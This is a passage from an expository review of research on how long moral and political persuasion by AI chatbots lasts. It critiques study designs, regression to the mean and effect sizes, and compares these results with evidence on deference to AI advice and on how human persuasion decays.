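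Memory of earlier ratings therefore usually leads a study to underestimate a conversation's effect. In the Hong Kong experiment, however, it may also have exaggerated the effect. After a chat about cats, participants could re-enter their old rating, but after discussing the event for five minutes, they were more likely to judge it afresh, which allows ratings to regress toward the mean. If so, even the matched neutral rounds understate how far the persuaded ratings would have drifted on their own. That would fit the supplementary results, in which the high control ratings held steady for five minutes and fell over two weeks.

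A control conversation about the same event would solve this problem too. A longer delay also weakens the influence of memory. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) found that most people could not remember their earlier survey answers after four months, and concluded that memory is a minor source of error by then. Researchers can also ask one randomly chosen group only at the end, to check whether being asked the first time affected the later answers.

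### Small samples and large effects

With few participants, a handful of unusual people can shift an average a long way. For the 26 people whom the chatbot pushed toward strictness, the reported p value implies that the true average change after two weeks could plausibly be anywhere from about half a point to two and a half points, before allowing for regression to the mean.

Small studies also tend to exaggerate effects. Teng and colleagues chose their sample size by assuming a large effect. If the true effect is modest, a study of that size will usually miss it, and will reach statistical significance mainly when chance has inflated the estimate. According to Jordan and colleagues, researchers who want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations need about 1,000 participants if they ask only afterward, and between 200 and 600 if they ask before and after. The main remedies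 for chance results are larger samples and preregistration, in which researchers publish their planned analysis before they see the data so that they cannot pick the most flattering one later.

Teng and colleagues claim that the effect strengthened over two weeks, but their own tests give no evidence that it did. They base the claim on standardized effects, which for the push toward strictness rise from 1.58 just after the chat to 2.27 at follow-up (2.07 in the abstract). Their test of whether ratings changed between those two points gives p > 0.999 for that push and, in the full sample, p = 0.691 for the push toward leniency. Ratings after the leniency push did fall by a further 0.17 points over the two weeks, but ratings in the neutral rounds fell by the same amount, so the drop is not evidence that the effect of the push grew.

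The reported standardized effects also look too large given the paper's other figures. Dividing the 1.25-point rise in the strict condition by the average spread of the two sets of ratings gives 0.95, not the reported 1.58. The same calculation gives 0.95 for the follow-up, so by this measure the effect did not grow.

Even 0.95 would not be comparable with an effect from a large trial that compares two randomly assigned groups. It divides a change within the same people, with nothing subtracted for the control condition, by an unusually small standard deviation. The first ratings in the strict condition had a standard deviation of 0.9, because that condition contains only ratings from the low end of the scale and each person's score averages several ratings. When 42 people in a pilot study rated the same eight events one by one, the standard deviations ranged from 2.0 to 2.8. Divided by a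 typical standard deviation of 2.4, the immediate rise of 1.25 points is about 0.5, and the fall of 0.50 points is about 0.2. Both results still include any effect of regression to the mean.

The pilot study is also relevant to Becker's phrase "moral standards". Teng and colleagues picked events that people rated near the middle of the scale, so that ratings could move in either direction, and the pilot raters were only moderately confident about them. In one event, a player passes the ball only to his close friends. A half-point change on such a case is weak evidence about the convictions people care most about.

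### Weaker results for punishment

The evidence that participants came to want a lighter punishment for the manager's favoritism is weak. One might expect that change if they had really come to see the favoritism as less wrong. Just after the conversations, the persuasion index for punishment was higher in the persuasive rounds than in the neutral ones (0.127 against 0.028, p = 0.026), but after two weeks the difference was no longer significant (0.069 against 0.036, p = 0.624). Punishment ratings did not change significantly at any point when the chatbot argued for leniency. When it argued for strictness, they rose from 3.23 to 3.94 just after the conversation and to 4.25 at the two-week follow-up, but only the follow-up rating differed significantly from the starting one.

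Punishment ratings shifted less than immorality ratings. Teng and colleagues point out that they had instructed the chatbot to change immorality ratings, not punishment ratings, and that psychologists regard punishment as a separate response that builds on earlier judgments of wrongness and blame. That explanation is reasonable, but the difference could also arise if part of the shift in immorality ratings were regression to the mean. The researchers sorted the rounds by the first immorality rating, so ratings that were high or low by chance should move back toward the average the second time. Punishment ratings should regress less because the researchers did not sort by them.

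### A before-and-after study without a control group

Karakaş and Jaeger's study of meat has a simpler design, in which all 101 participants talked with ChatGPT-4o. Afterwards, they were less committed to eating meat and less convinced that it is necessary and natural. Their beliefs that it is normal and nice did not weaken.

Regression to the mean is less of a concern here than in the Hong Kong experiment, because the comparison uses everyone's answers instead of sorting them into high and low. Upward and downward drifts roughly cancel out in the average of the whole group. The uneven pattern is also evidence against the possibility that participants simply wanted to please, which might have lowered all the ratings. That evidence is weak, because participants could have thought it more plausible to change their answers about whether meat is necessary, which sounds like a question of fact,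 than about whether they enjoy it.

Without a control group, the study can't show how much of the change ChatGPT's side of the conversation caused. Thinking about meat for ten minutes, or answering the same questions twice, might have caused some of it. Randomly assigning half the participants to a chat about an unrelated subject would have controlled for the effect of repeated questions, and a leaflet with the same arguments would have shown whether the conversation added anything. The study also can't show whether the change outlasted the session, because it included no later measurement. Karakaş and Jaeger call it a proof of concept and describe the evidence as preliminary. They preregistered the study and have made the data public, so other researchers can check the analysis and rerun the experiment with a control group.

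## Finding out whether people weighed the reasons or deferred to the AI

A well-controlled experiment may show that a chatbot changed Maria's view of factory farming without showing how. Perhaps she thought about the comparison with dogs and found that she couldn't defend treating pigs differently. Or perhaps she deferred to the chatbot, accepting its conclusion because it seemed knowledgeable, without judging the reasons herself. Her rating could rise by 15 points either way, but there is reason to expect a view she worked out for herself to last longer.

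Deference is often sensible. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) gives the example of a physicist who says there are more than four phases of matter. Few of us could check this, but we are right to believe it. People can also defer in part. A friend might talk you out of buying a flashy mountain bike by reminding you that you only want to cycle five flat miles to work, and you might agree partly because you see her point and partly because you trust her.

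Many philosophers think deference is more troubling on moral questions than on other questions. It seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a priest or an ethics professor says so, even if the professor is right. Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that people who defer may gain a true belief but not moral understanding, which includes grasping why something is wrong and being able to apply that to new cases. If Maria accepts on a chatbot's word that keeping a sow in a narrow crate is wrong, she is no better placed to judge a salmon farm. Others object that deference is inauthentic, or that people who let someone else make their moral decisions will get worse at making them.

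Some defenders of "artificial moral advisers", AI systems meant to improve people's moral judgment, argue that if an AI judges more reliably than its user and with less bias, following its advice should lead to better conduct. They care more about that result than about how the user reached the view. Others accept the objection and want a different kind of adviser, such as the Socratic assistant proposed by Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers, which would question users instead of giving them verdicts. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, argue that advice improves people's moral motivation by inspiring them to act well, not by merely telling them what to do. A chatbot's lack of moral convictions also matters less if users judge its reasons for themselves, because a reason can be good even if its source is untrustworthy.

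### Advice with and without an argument

The experimental work began with *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023). On December 14, 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. A week later, they showed Americans one of these answers, attributed either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor", and asked for a verdict on one of two versions of the trolley problem. The advice changed people's verdicts on both versions, and knowing that it came from a chatbot made little difference. When asked whether to push a stranger off a bridge, most people agreed with the answer they had read.

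Participants also underestimated how much the advice influenced them. Eighty percent said they would have given the same verdict without it. But the verdicts participants said they would have given without advice also differed depending on the advice they had seen, which should not happen if they could discount it.

Krügel and colleagues analysed only 767 of the 1,851 people they recruited, because they had planned to exclude anyone who could not identify both the adviser and the advice afterwards. The result therefore describes people who were paying attention. Excluding people after they have read the advice can also make the groups less comparable, for instance if people who disliked the advice were more likely to misremember it.

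*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two follow-up studies with a total of 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice again had much the same effect as an expert's, and it also affected some non-moral decisions. It did not affect every decision, and those based on negative emotions were particularly hard to influence.

The 2023 experiment did not show whether ChatGPT's arguments had persuaded people, since every answer included one. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) reused two of those answers but showed half of the participants only the advice, without the argument. The table gives the share of the 1,269 people analyzed who then said that pushing the stranger was right.

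| Adviser and advice | With an argument | Without an argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, for pushing | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT, against pushing | 27% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor", for pushing | 75% | 78% |
| "Moral advisor", against pushing | 18% | 19% |

ChatGPT's advice made a difference of 43 percentage points with an argument and 54 without one. None of the comparisons between advice with and without an argument was statistically significant. People noticed the arguments, because they rated advice that had one as more plausible, but they were no more likely to follow it.

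Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find a moral dilemma unpleasant, take any advice as a way out, and then persuade themselves that the advice was sound, much as Haidt would expect. Among people who followed advice that included an argument, those who thought it came from ChatGPT found it more plausible than those who thought the same words came from a moral adviser (4.31 against 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6). The researchers think the ChatGPT group was making up for ChatGPT's lack of moral authority. That is rather speculative, because the comparison leaves out everyone who rejected the advice, and different kinds of people may have rejected each adviser. The published version, *Justification optional* (2026), says more cautiously that advice might offer an easy escape from a dilemma.

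### Three experiments on everyday dilemmas

Landes and colleagues chose problems that someone might really take to a chatbot, rather than rare dilemmas such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In one, a person has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it could sell for $300 online. Participants, all in the UK, answered on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

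In the first study, 189 people read six such dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o. Some participants saw only advice favoring the selfish option, and others saw only advice favoring the altruistic one. They were told the advice came from either ChatGPT or "Frederick Shields", who supposedly had a PhD in philosophy. Answers were about 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100), but his name did not make the advice detectably more persuasive. However, the study was small enough that, within its margin of error, the name could have strengthened or weakened the effect of the advice by around 10 points.

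In the second study, 490 participants each judged one of two dilemmas, then asked a chatbot called AdviceAI their own questions. The chatbot gave half of them useful answers and the rest useless ones, such as recommending interpretive dance and potted plants to someone whose teammates were not doing their share. Everyone then saw sensible advice on the original dilemma that appeared to come from the same chatbot, and judged the dilemma again.

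Participants noticed the difference, rating the useful AdviceAI at 38 and the useless one at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50. Yet the chatbot's record had no detectable effect on how far they followed the final advice. The estimates imply that the useful chatbot produced a shift of about 18 points after selfish advice and about 6 after altruistic advice, compared with about 18 and 11 for the useless one. The margin of error suggests that a bad record reduced the useful chatbot's combined effect of 24 points by no more than about 5 points.

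This makes it unlikely that participants deferred to an adviser because it had proved reliable. But they might still have deferred to any advice that looked respectable. By the end, the useless chatbot's average rating had risen to about zero, so some participants were evidently willing to give it another chance.

The third study therefore varied the reasons. All 663 participants used a chatbot that had given useful answers, and all received a recommendation to take the selfish option. One group read the recommendation with the same good reasons as before. Another read it with a neutral restatement of the dilemma, of similar length, that gave no reasons. The third group read it with absurd reasons, including that laptops become sentient and may resent a low price, and that fortune-telling squirrels favor the sale.

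People who judge reasons for themselves should be moved more by a recommendation with good reasons than by one with no reasons. One group read a recommendation with good reasons, and another read one with none. Across the two groups, the average answer moved 8.4 points toward the selfish option, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the groups did not differ significantly. This suggests that people deferred, because the recommendation was the only thing added to the dilemma for both groups.

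The absurd reasons show that the deference had limits. Answers moved 6.9 points away from the recommendation when the chatbot gave absurd reasons, but 6.9 points toward it when the chatbot gave no reasons. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check each piece of advice for obvious faults and follow it if it seems good enough. They had not predicted the movement away from the recommendation and advise caution about it. No group answered twice without advice, so we also can't tell how far answers would have drifted on their own.

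The main conclusion also calls for caution. If the two groups were equal in size, the published averages imply a shift of about 10 points after good reasons and about 7 after none. The 3-point difference could easily be due to chance, but by my calculation the data are also compatible with a true difference of up to about 7 points. Good reasons might therefore have doubled the recommendation's effect without this study detecting it.

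The good reasons also contained little that people didn't already know. Anyone reading about the laptop can see that $300 is more than $200, and the "no reasons" version mentioned both prices. A bare recommendation could have prompted people to reconsider things they had underrated, which is closer to weighing reasons than to deferring. A group that received the reasons without any recommendation would help to separate these explanations, but neither this study nor the trolley experiments included one. If that group's answers hardly changed, deference would be much the better explanation. Reasons might also have more effect on issues where the chatbot can provide new information, such as how farms treat hens.

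In Landes and colleagues' first study, advice attributed to ChatGPT had a significant effect in only three of six dilemmas. They built the later studies on two dilemmas for which the advice had clearly worked, so the figures also don't describe moral advice in general.

### Arguing back

In all these experiments, participants read the crucial advice but could not dispute it. People can dispute advice in an actual conversation, and whether they do may depend on what they think they are talking to.

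*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed their partner was an AI and others believed it was another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and was instructed to argue against each person's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI changed their minds more. They also disagreed openly less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. The underlying paper is by Tomaino and S. Jung, in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*.

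Tomaino explains that people see little point in arguing with something they can't persuade. In pilot studies, many described an AI's position as fixed or hard-coded. When people do argue, they think of reasons for the view they already hold, which strengthens it. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or when they gave them the goal of persuading their partner. It disappeared when participants read a message they could not answer. This fits the studies of written advice, in which naming an AI as the source made little difference.

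Other conversation experiments have had conflicting results, though. Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had a model argue with 955 people about conspiracy theories and other poorly supported beliefs. It was about equally effective whether they thought it was an AI or a human expert. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that confidence in a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 fell by 7 points when people thought their partner was an AI and by about 13 when they thought it was human. They found no clear difference in counterarguing between the two groups. But they excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human, and if such skeptics are harder to persuade, excluding them would exaggerate the human label's advantage.

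The difference in topics may explain part of the disagreement. Few people care deeply about when others exercise, while someone who believes a COVID conspiracy theory may distrust AI and be strongly attached to the belief. Moral questions include both kinds of topic. Tomaino's result is therefore a reasonable guide to how people might discuss the laptop with a chatbot, but a weaker guide to how they would discuss abortion.

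A person can also argue less without thinking less. Maria might stay quiet because she isn't interested, or because she is considering the point without having to defend herself. The transcripts would look similar in both cases, but the resulting views would quite possibly differ in durability.

### What careful thought should do for durability

The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986, is the best-known theory linking how people change their minds to how long the change lasts. "Elaboration" means examining a message's claims and relating them to what one already knows. People do more of it when the issue matters to them and they have the time and knowledge. They then respond mainly to the merits of the arguments, which is known as the central route to persuasion. When they think less, they rely more on cues such as the speaker's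 expertise, which is known as the peripheral route. The two routes are ends of a continuum, and most persuasion involves some of each.

Both routes can produce the same immediate change. The model predicts that change based on careful thought will last longer and resist counterarguments better. People who think an argument through connect the new view to their other beliefs, so they can reconstruct it after forgetting the conversation and defend it when challenged. A view based on a cue lacks these connections and may fade once the person forgets the cue or stops trusting it.

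Suppose Maria and another participant, Tom, both move from 40 to 55, Maria by working through the comparison with dogs and Tom by taking the chatbot's word. If the model is right, Tom's rating should have fallen further after a month, and the cousin who farms should persuade him more easily. Now suppose both learn that the chatbot's operator had instructed it to argue against meat. That would remove Tom's reason for the view but wouldn't weaken Maria's comparison, so telling participants something like this would be a useful way to find out who had deferred.

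Views adopted by deferring to an AI might last longer than this suggests, for two reasons. One is that people can keep asking the AI. A human expert may give advice only once, but a chatbot on a phone can repeat its recommendation whenever the question comes up, so Tom may never need to remember why he agreed. His view would then depend on the chatbot's advice staying the same, and that advice may change. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next.

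People may also not know that they have deferred. Most participants in the 2023 trolley experiment believed they would have reached the same verdict unaided. Someone who thinks a view is their own may later invent reasons for it and defend it to friends. The view would then have the support that, according to the model, makes views last, even though it began as deference.

It is also unclear how to classify the participants in the third laptop study under the model. Its usual test of how hard people are thinking is whether strong arguments persuade them more than weak ones. By that test, the participants were thinking to some extent, since answers after good reasons and after absurd ones differed by roughly 17 points. But people can reject absurd reasons without much thought, so reasons that sound plausible but fail on inspection would be a better test.

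No one seems to have tested the prediction about durability for moral advice from AI. Landes and colleagues suspect that the effects they observed may be fairly short-lived, because people seemed to respond to peripheral cues. But they, like Krügel and colleagues, took all their measurements in one session. There is evidence that AI's effects on other questions faded no faster than those of human persuaders, but this doesn't settle the matter, since people can defer to humans too.

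Researchers would need to vary how much people think, not just repeat the third study with a follow-up a month later. If the people who read good reasons ignored them and deferred, the model predicts that their views would fade as fast as those of people who read none. Researchers could, for example, ask a randomly chosen half to explain the argument in their own words before giving a second rating, then compare the halves a month later, before and after presenting a counterargument. If answers varied as much as in the third study, detecting a 3.5-point difference between the halves, which is half the effect of the bare recommendation, would take around 600 people in each.

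## Measuring how persuasion fades, and how long it lasts when humans persuade

When researchers bring participants back after a month, they can express what is left of a change as a retention share, the effect at follow-up divided by the immediate effect in the same people. Take the earlier example, in which average ratings started at 40 and rose to 52 after a chat about meat, but only to 43 after one about gardening. If the averages a month later are 47 and 44, then

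retention share = (47 − 44) / (52 − 43) = 3 / 9 ≈ 33%

Without the gardeners, the researcher would see that 7 of the persuaded group's 12 points remained and would report 58%.

Coppock (2017) points out in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* that the retention share describes a group and can mislead about individuals. Suppose half the participants change their minds immediately but change back before the follow-up, by which time the other half have changed theirs. The retention share is 100%, although nobody's immediate change lasted.

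The retention share is also uncertain because both the later effect and the immediate effect it is divided by are uncertain. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 30, each effect has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the immediate effect could be anywhere from 3 to 15 points and the later one anywhere from −3 to 9. If people's two ratings correlate at 0.66, as they did for Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's dilemmas, these data are compatible with any retention share from well below zero to about 84%. Ten times as many participants would narrow the range to roughly 15% to 49%. The uncertainty is greatest when the immediate effect is close to zero, because small changes in it then change the retention share a lot. In one of Coppock's experiments, the retention share after ten days was 99%, with a margin of error of more than 220 percentage points.

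Many researchers skip the division and ask only whether the follow-up effect is statistically significant. If it isn't, they tend to conclude that the effect has gone, which doesn't follow. Coppock cites an experiment by Druckman and Nelson in which one way of describing a bill raised support for it by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. Ten days later, when only about half the participants answered again, the effect was 0.41 points, which was not significantly different from either zero or 0.71.

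### Participants who don't come back

Attrition, the loss of participants before the follow-up, makes estimates less precise and can also bias them. Suppose a persuasive chat had no lasting effect, so the persuaded and control groups would both average 40 a month later if everyone answered. But a fifth of the persuaded group resented being lectured and don't respond. They would have averaged 20, so the remaining four-fifths average 45. If the people who drop out of the control group are typical of it, that group still averages 40, and the follow-up shows a 5-point effect that doesn't exist.

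Researchers usually check first whether the groups dropped out at different rates. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) got answers from 84% of their online participants after ten days and 69% after thirty, with no significant difference between groups (p = 0.10 and p = 0.61). Some studies lose far more people. In one experiment in *Dynamic Persuasion*, by Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), 1,487 of 3,816 participants (39%) returned after a week. Equal dropout rates are reassuring but not conclusive, because different kinds of people might leave each group. For example, meat-eaters might drop out after a lecture about meat, while vegetarians drop out at the same rate from a comparison group that chatted about gardening.

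Reweighting corrects for differences that the researcher has measured, such as age, but not for unmeasured ones, such as resentment. If half of the younger participants and 80% of the older ones return, counting each returning younger participant as two people and each older one as 1.25 restores the original mix of ages.

Bounds show how far the missing answers could change the result. Suppose a fifth of each group is missing, and the rest average 47 in the persuaded group and 44 among the gardeners. If every missing person in the persuaded group would have answered 0 and every missing gardener would have answered 100, the true effect would be −17.6 points. Under the opposite assumption, it would be 22.4 points. This range is certain to contain the effect in the sample, but it is too wide to be very useful.

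Researchers can get a narrower range by assuming that the persuasive chat may have stopped some people from returning but never caused anyone to return. If 90% of the gardening group and 80% of the persuaded group return, about a ninth of those returning from the gardening group would have dropped out if they had been given the persuasive chat about meat. The researcher can't tell which ones, so she calculates the effect twice, first leaving out the ninth with the highest ratings and then the ninth with the lowest. Apart from chance error, the effect among people who would have returned after either chat lies between the two results.

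### Two shapes of decay

In the simplest model of decay, a constant fraction of the effect disappears in each period:

effect after *t* days = initial effect × *s*<sup>*t*</sup>

Here *s* is the share of the effect that survives each day. The effect always takes the same time to halve, called its half-life. With a half-life of ten days, a 9-point effect falls to 4.5 points after ten days, 2.25 after twenty and 1.1 after thirty, and after a year it is too small to measure.

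The alternative is that one part of the effect fades quickly and another part stays:

effect after *t* days = fading part × *s*<sup>*t*</sup> + lasting part

Suppose 4.5 of the 9 points last and the other 4.5 have a half-life of two days. After ten days the effect is 4.6 points, which no ordinary experiment could distinguish from the 4.5 points that the first model predicts. After a year, 4.5 points remain. Researchers can therefore learn little about the long run from a single follow-up, and they have observed even a "lasting" part only up to the final measurement.

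The choice of curve matters with real data too. In *How Quickly We Forget*, Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013) estimated how long the effect of television advertising lasted in the 2000 US presidential election. The constant-fraction curve gave a half-life of 11 days, while a power curve, which falls steeply and then flattens out, gave 2 days from the same data. They preferred the curves that flatten out because simpler comparisons of recent and older ads showed the same pattern, and they put the half-life at about 4 days.

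### Political advertising

In January 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let political scientists randomize when its television ads would start in 18 media markets and how heavily they would run. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) tracked opinion with a daily telephone poll. According to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials, Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points better in weeks when the ads aired, but their effect on opinion in the following week was −0.17 points. The main ad showed sweeping landscapes while Perry talked about his pride in Texas, so it gave viewers few arguments to remember.

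Hill and colleagues found a similar pattern in observational data, comparing the interview answers of about 12,000 people with the ads that had run in their areas. Per viewing, presidential ads shown on the day of the interview had 38 times the effect of ads from the previous six weeks. Perhaps 5% to 10% of an ad's initial effect remained after six weeks. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, the immediate effect was larger, but its half-life was only one or two days, and they detected no lasting effect.

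Even so, a small lasting effect can add up when ads keep running. In a simulated presidential race, one candidate ran twice as many ads as the other for six weeks. About half of the resulting advantage on Election Day came from the last week of ads and half from the five weeks before. Short-lived changes also affected actual votes. Per viewing, ads shown the day before the 2000 election affected county results about 28 times as much as ads from the preceding six weeks.

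### Newspaper opinion articles

The effects of arguments in print seem to last longer. Coppock and colleagues randomly assigned more than 3,500 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to read one of five published opinion articles or none. The articles argued for libertarian positions, such as a flat income tax or vouchers in place of government-run health care for veterans. Reading one took two to four minutes and moved people's answers on its subject by 0.43 to 0.92 points on a seven-point scale.

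Ten days later, 52% of the effect remained, and after thirty days 50% did. If the effect had kept shrinking by the same fraction every ten days, only about 14% would have remained after thirty. A curve that levels off above zero fits much better, although a curve that flexible could fit almost any three measurements. The researchers repeated the experiment with 2,181 journalists, congressional staff, law professors and other professionals. The immediate effects were mostly smaller, and again roughly half remained after ten days.

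Coppock and colleagues suggest that an article does two things. It brings a consideration to the front of the reader's mind, which wears off, and it supplies information, which stays. The experiment did not test this. Participants were also paid to read articles that many of them would have skipped in a newspaper, and they read them without a reply from the other side. (The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, paid the participants and employed two of the three researchers, who registered most of their analyses in advance.)

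### Conversations on the doorstep

The strongest evidence that a brief conversation can have a lasting effect comes from Miami. In December 2014, the county passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination, and 56 canvassers later went door to door to talk with voters about it. In conversations of about ten minutes, they asked voters to explain their views and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. They also asked each voter to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider what that experience suggested about transgender people's lives.

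The researchers had first recruited 1,825 voters for what looked like an unrelated opinion survey. They randomly assigned half to this conversation and half to one about recycling, then compared only the 501 people who came to the door, so that the two groups wouldn't differ in their willingness to open the door to a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 100, the conversation made people about 10 points warmer toward transgender people. The difference was still there in surveys three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months later. Because the first survey came after three days, it would have missed any part of the effect that faded before then, so we can't calculate from these figures what share of the initial effect lasted.

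The Miami researchers also tested whether the change withstood opposing messages by showing participants a real political ad attacking such laws. At six weeks, before the ad, the persuaded group supported the law more than the control group did, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. The ad lowered support in both groups but left a gap of 0.40. By three months the ad's effect had worn off, and the gap was 0.30. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on warmth. The groups had not differed on the law in the first two surveys, perhaps because many people in the control group didn't know the word "transgender", which the researchers defined in later surveys. The last two gaps are also significant only in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction.

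The arguments may not be why the change lasted. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) reports three further experiments, in which 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters about unauthorized immigrants or transgender people. In the first, conversations that used only arguments had no detectable effect. Otherwise identical conversations in which canvasser and voter also exchanged personal stories, without judging each other, had an effect that lasted at least four months. The effect was small, at 0.08 standard deviations, or 2.4 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 30.

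Haidt would expect stories to succeed where arguments fail, but the result also fits May and Kumar's view that lasting change needs empathy and reasoning together, since the successful conversations contained both. Arguments can still work, as the opinion articles show. The results may differ simply because people defend their views on immigration harder than their views on Amtrak.

Later work tested which kind of story matters. The Miami canvassers had relied heavily on asking voters about times they had been judged themselves. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (2023), Kalla and Broockman separate that approach from others, and their evidence supports "perspective-getting", in which the voter hears about the experiences of someone from the group facing prejudice. A chatbot can only relay such stories from other people.

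Talking in person does not by itself make persuasion last. In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman warn political campaigns that voters have often forgotten early attempts to persuade them by the time they vote.

### The sleeper effect

Persuasion occasionally grows with time. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and other psychologists measured American soldiers' opinions either five days or nine weeks after they watched an army propaganda film, and found a larger effect after nine weeks. They called this a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people first discount a message because they distrust its source, but later remember the arguments and either forget the source or no longer connect the two.

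*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets, mostly from students, with an average delay of 18 days. When the source was credible, agreement with the message fell by 0.21 standard deviations over that time. When people had a reason to distrust the message, agreement rose by 0.08, but it rose by the same amount among people who had received no message. On average, then, distrusted messages kept the little influence they had but did not gain any.

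Persuasion did grow over time, but only when the message was persuasive in its own right, people were able and motivated to think about it, and they learned that the source was unreliable after hearing the arguments rather than before. These conditions are less certain than the averages because they come from comparing different experiments, in which the typical group that distrusted the message had only 27 people.

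A researcher could easily create the same conditions with a chatbot. Suppose she tells Tom, who took the chatbot's word that eating meat is wrong, that its operator had instructed it to argue that side. He might drop the view at once and drift back to it a month later, having forgotten why he dropped it. She would need to ask him again after a delay before concluding that the disclosure had undone the persuasion. (A credible source can produce growth too. Albarracin, Kumkale and Vento (2017), in *How People Can Become Persuaded by Weak Messages Presented by Credible Communicators*, describe a sleeper effect in which weak messages gain influence because people trusted whoever delivered them.)

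### What makes a change last

Advertisements, articles and doorstep conversations differ in topic, audience and method, so comparing them can't show why some changes last. In 18 experiments, 14 of them repeats of other researchers' work, Coppock found essentially no relationship between the size of an effect and the share left after about ten days. That share averaged 44%.

For ten of the experiments, he had also publicly registered predictions beforehand about which effects would last. He expected the effects of new information to persist, and expected little persistence from wording that only made people give more weight to something they already knew. The retention shares averaged 58% where he predicted strong persistence, 34% where he predicted moderate persistence and 18% where he predicted weak persistence. The table shows five of the experiments.

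| What participants saw | Retention share after about 10 days | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research findings on whether the death penalty deters crime | 93% | ±16 |
| Videos arguing for or against a higher minimum wage | 62% | ±12 |
| Opinion articles | 52% | ±6 |
| A statement of what most economists think | 15% | ±8 |
| A question about gun control worded around safety or rights | −6% | ±63 |

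The low figure for economists comes from the case closest to deference, in which participants learned which answer the experts favored. After ten days, most of the effect had gone. In the other cases, where participants saw evidence or a developed argument, at least half remained. This fits the elaboration likelihood model's prediction that views people have thought through last longer, but the topics also differed, which may explain some of the gap.

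Some of the apparent advantage of information could also come from who took part. All five experiments in which Coppock predicted strong persistence used only Mechanical Turk workers. He ran three of the others on both those workers and a nationally representative sample, and in two of them the retention share was much higher among the workers (49% against 12%, and 60% against 21%).

Hill and colleagues attribute the rapid decay of advertising's effects to how little thought most viewers give it, though they did not measure how hard viewers were thinking. They cite more direct evidence from Chong and Druckman, who presented people with strong arguments about urban growth. After 21 days, the change in opinion had largely decayed in all but the few who scored highest on a questionnaire about enjoying effortful thought. In earlier decades, psychologists tried to make change last by having people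 write out their reactions or by repeating the message. These methods often worked, but they required far more of people than ordinary persuasion does.

Of these, repetition is the easiest for a chatbot to supply. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* reports an experiment in which 2,588 people received either one or three messages about climate change. At first, three messages persuaded people no more than one did, but a week later 83% of their effect remained, compared with 32% for a single message. By eight weeks the advantage was gone, and only 6% to 8% of people were still persuaded in either group. The plateau that Coppock and colleagues saw at thirty days may not have lasted through a second month.

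## Follow-ups after AI conversations on political and factual questions

The follow-ups after human persuasion end within about four months. In research on AI conversations, one team re-surveyed people after as long as ten months, and another experiment had nearly 77,000 participants. No studies of moral belief are close to these in size or length. But the AI studies covered government policies, presidential candidates and conspiracy theories rather than right and wrong as such, so they can only suggest how a change like Maria's might fade.

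### One month after a political argument

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Nineteen language models argued for set positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Averaged across versions of the AI, the conversations moved ratings by 9.4 points.

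In their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up after one month with people who had talked with GPT-4o. Among those who answered at both times, 36% of the immediate effect remained after conversations about ten issues that had moderate public support to begin with, and 42% remained after conversations about a much wider set of issues.

The experiments also tested what made the AI persuasive by randomly giving the models one of eight instructions. Models told to supply plenty of facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out the person's views before arguing, did worse than those given the basic instruction. This is nearly the reverse of what Kalla and Broockman found in door-to-door canvassing, where arguments alone had no detectable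 effect and exchanging stories had a lasting one. However, the AI comparison covers only immediate effects, and a strategy that is less persuasive at first might still have a larger effect after a month. The comparison is also a reason to be cautious about extending these results to moral questions, because a chatbot has few facts to supply on some of them.

### The "third" that remained after election conversations

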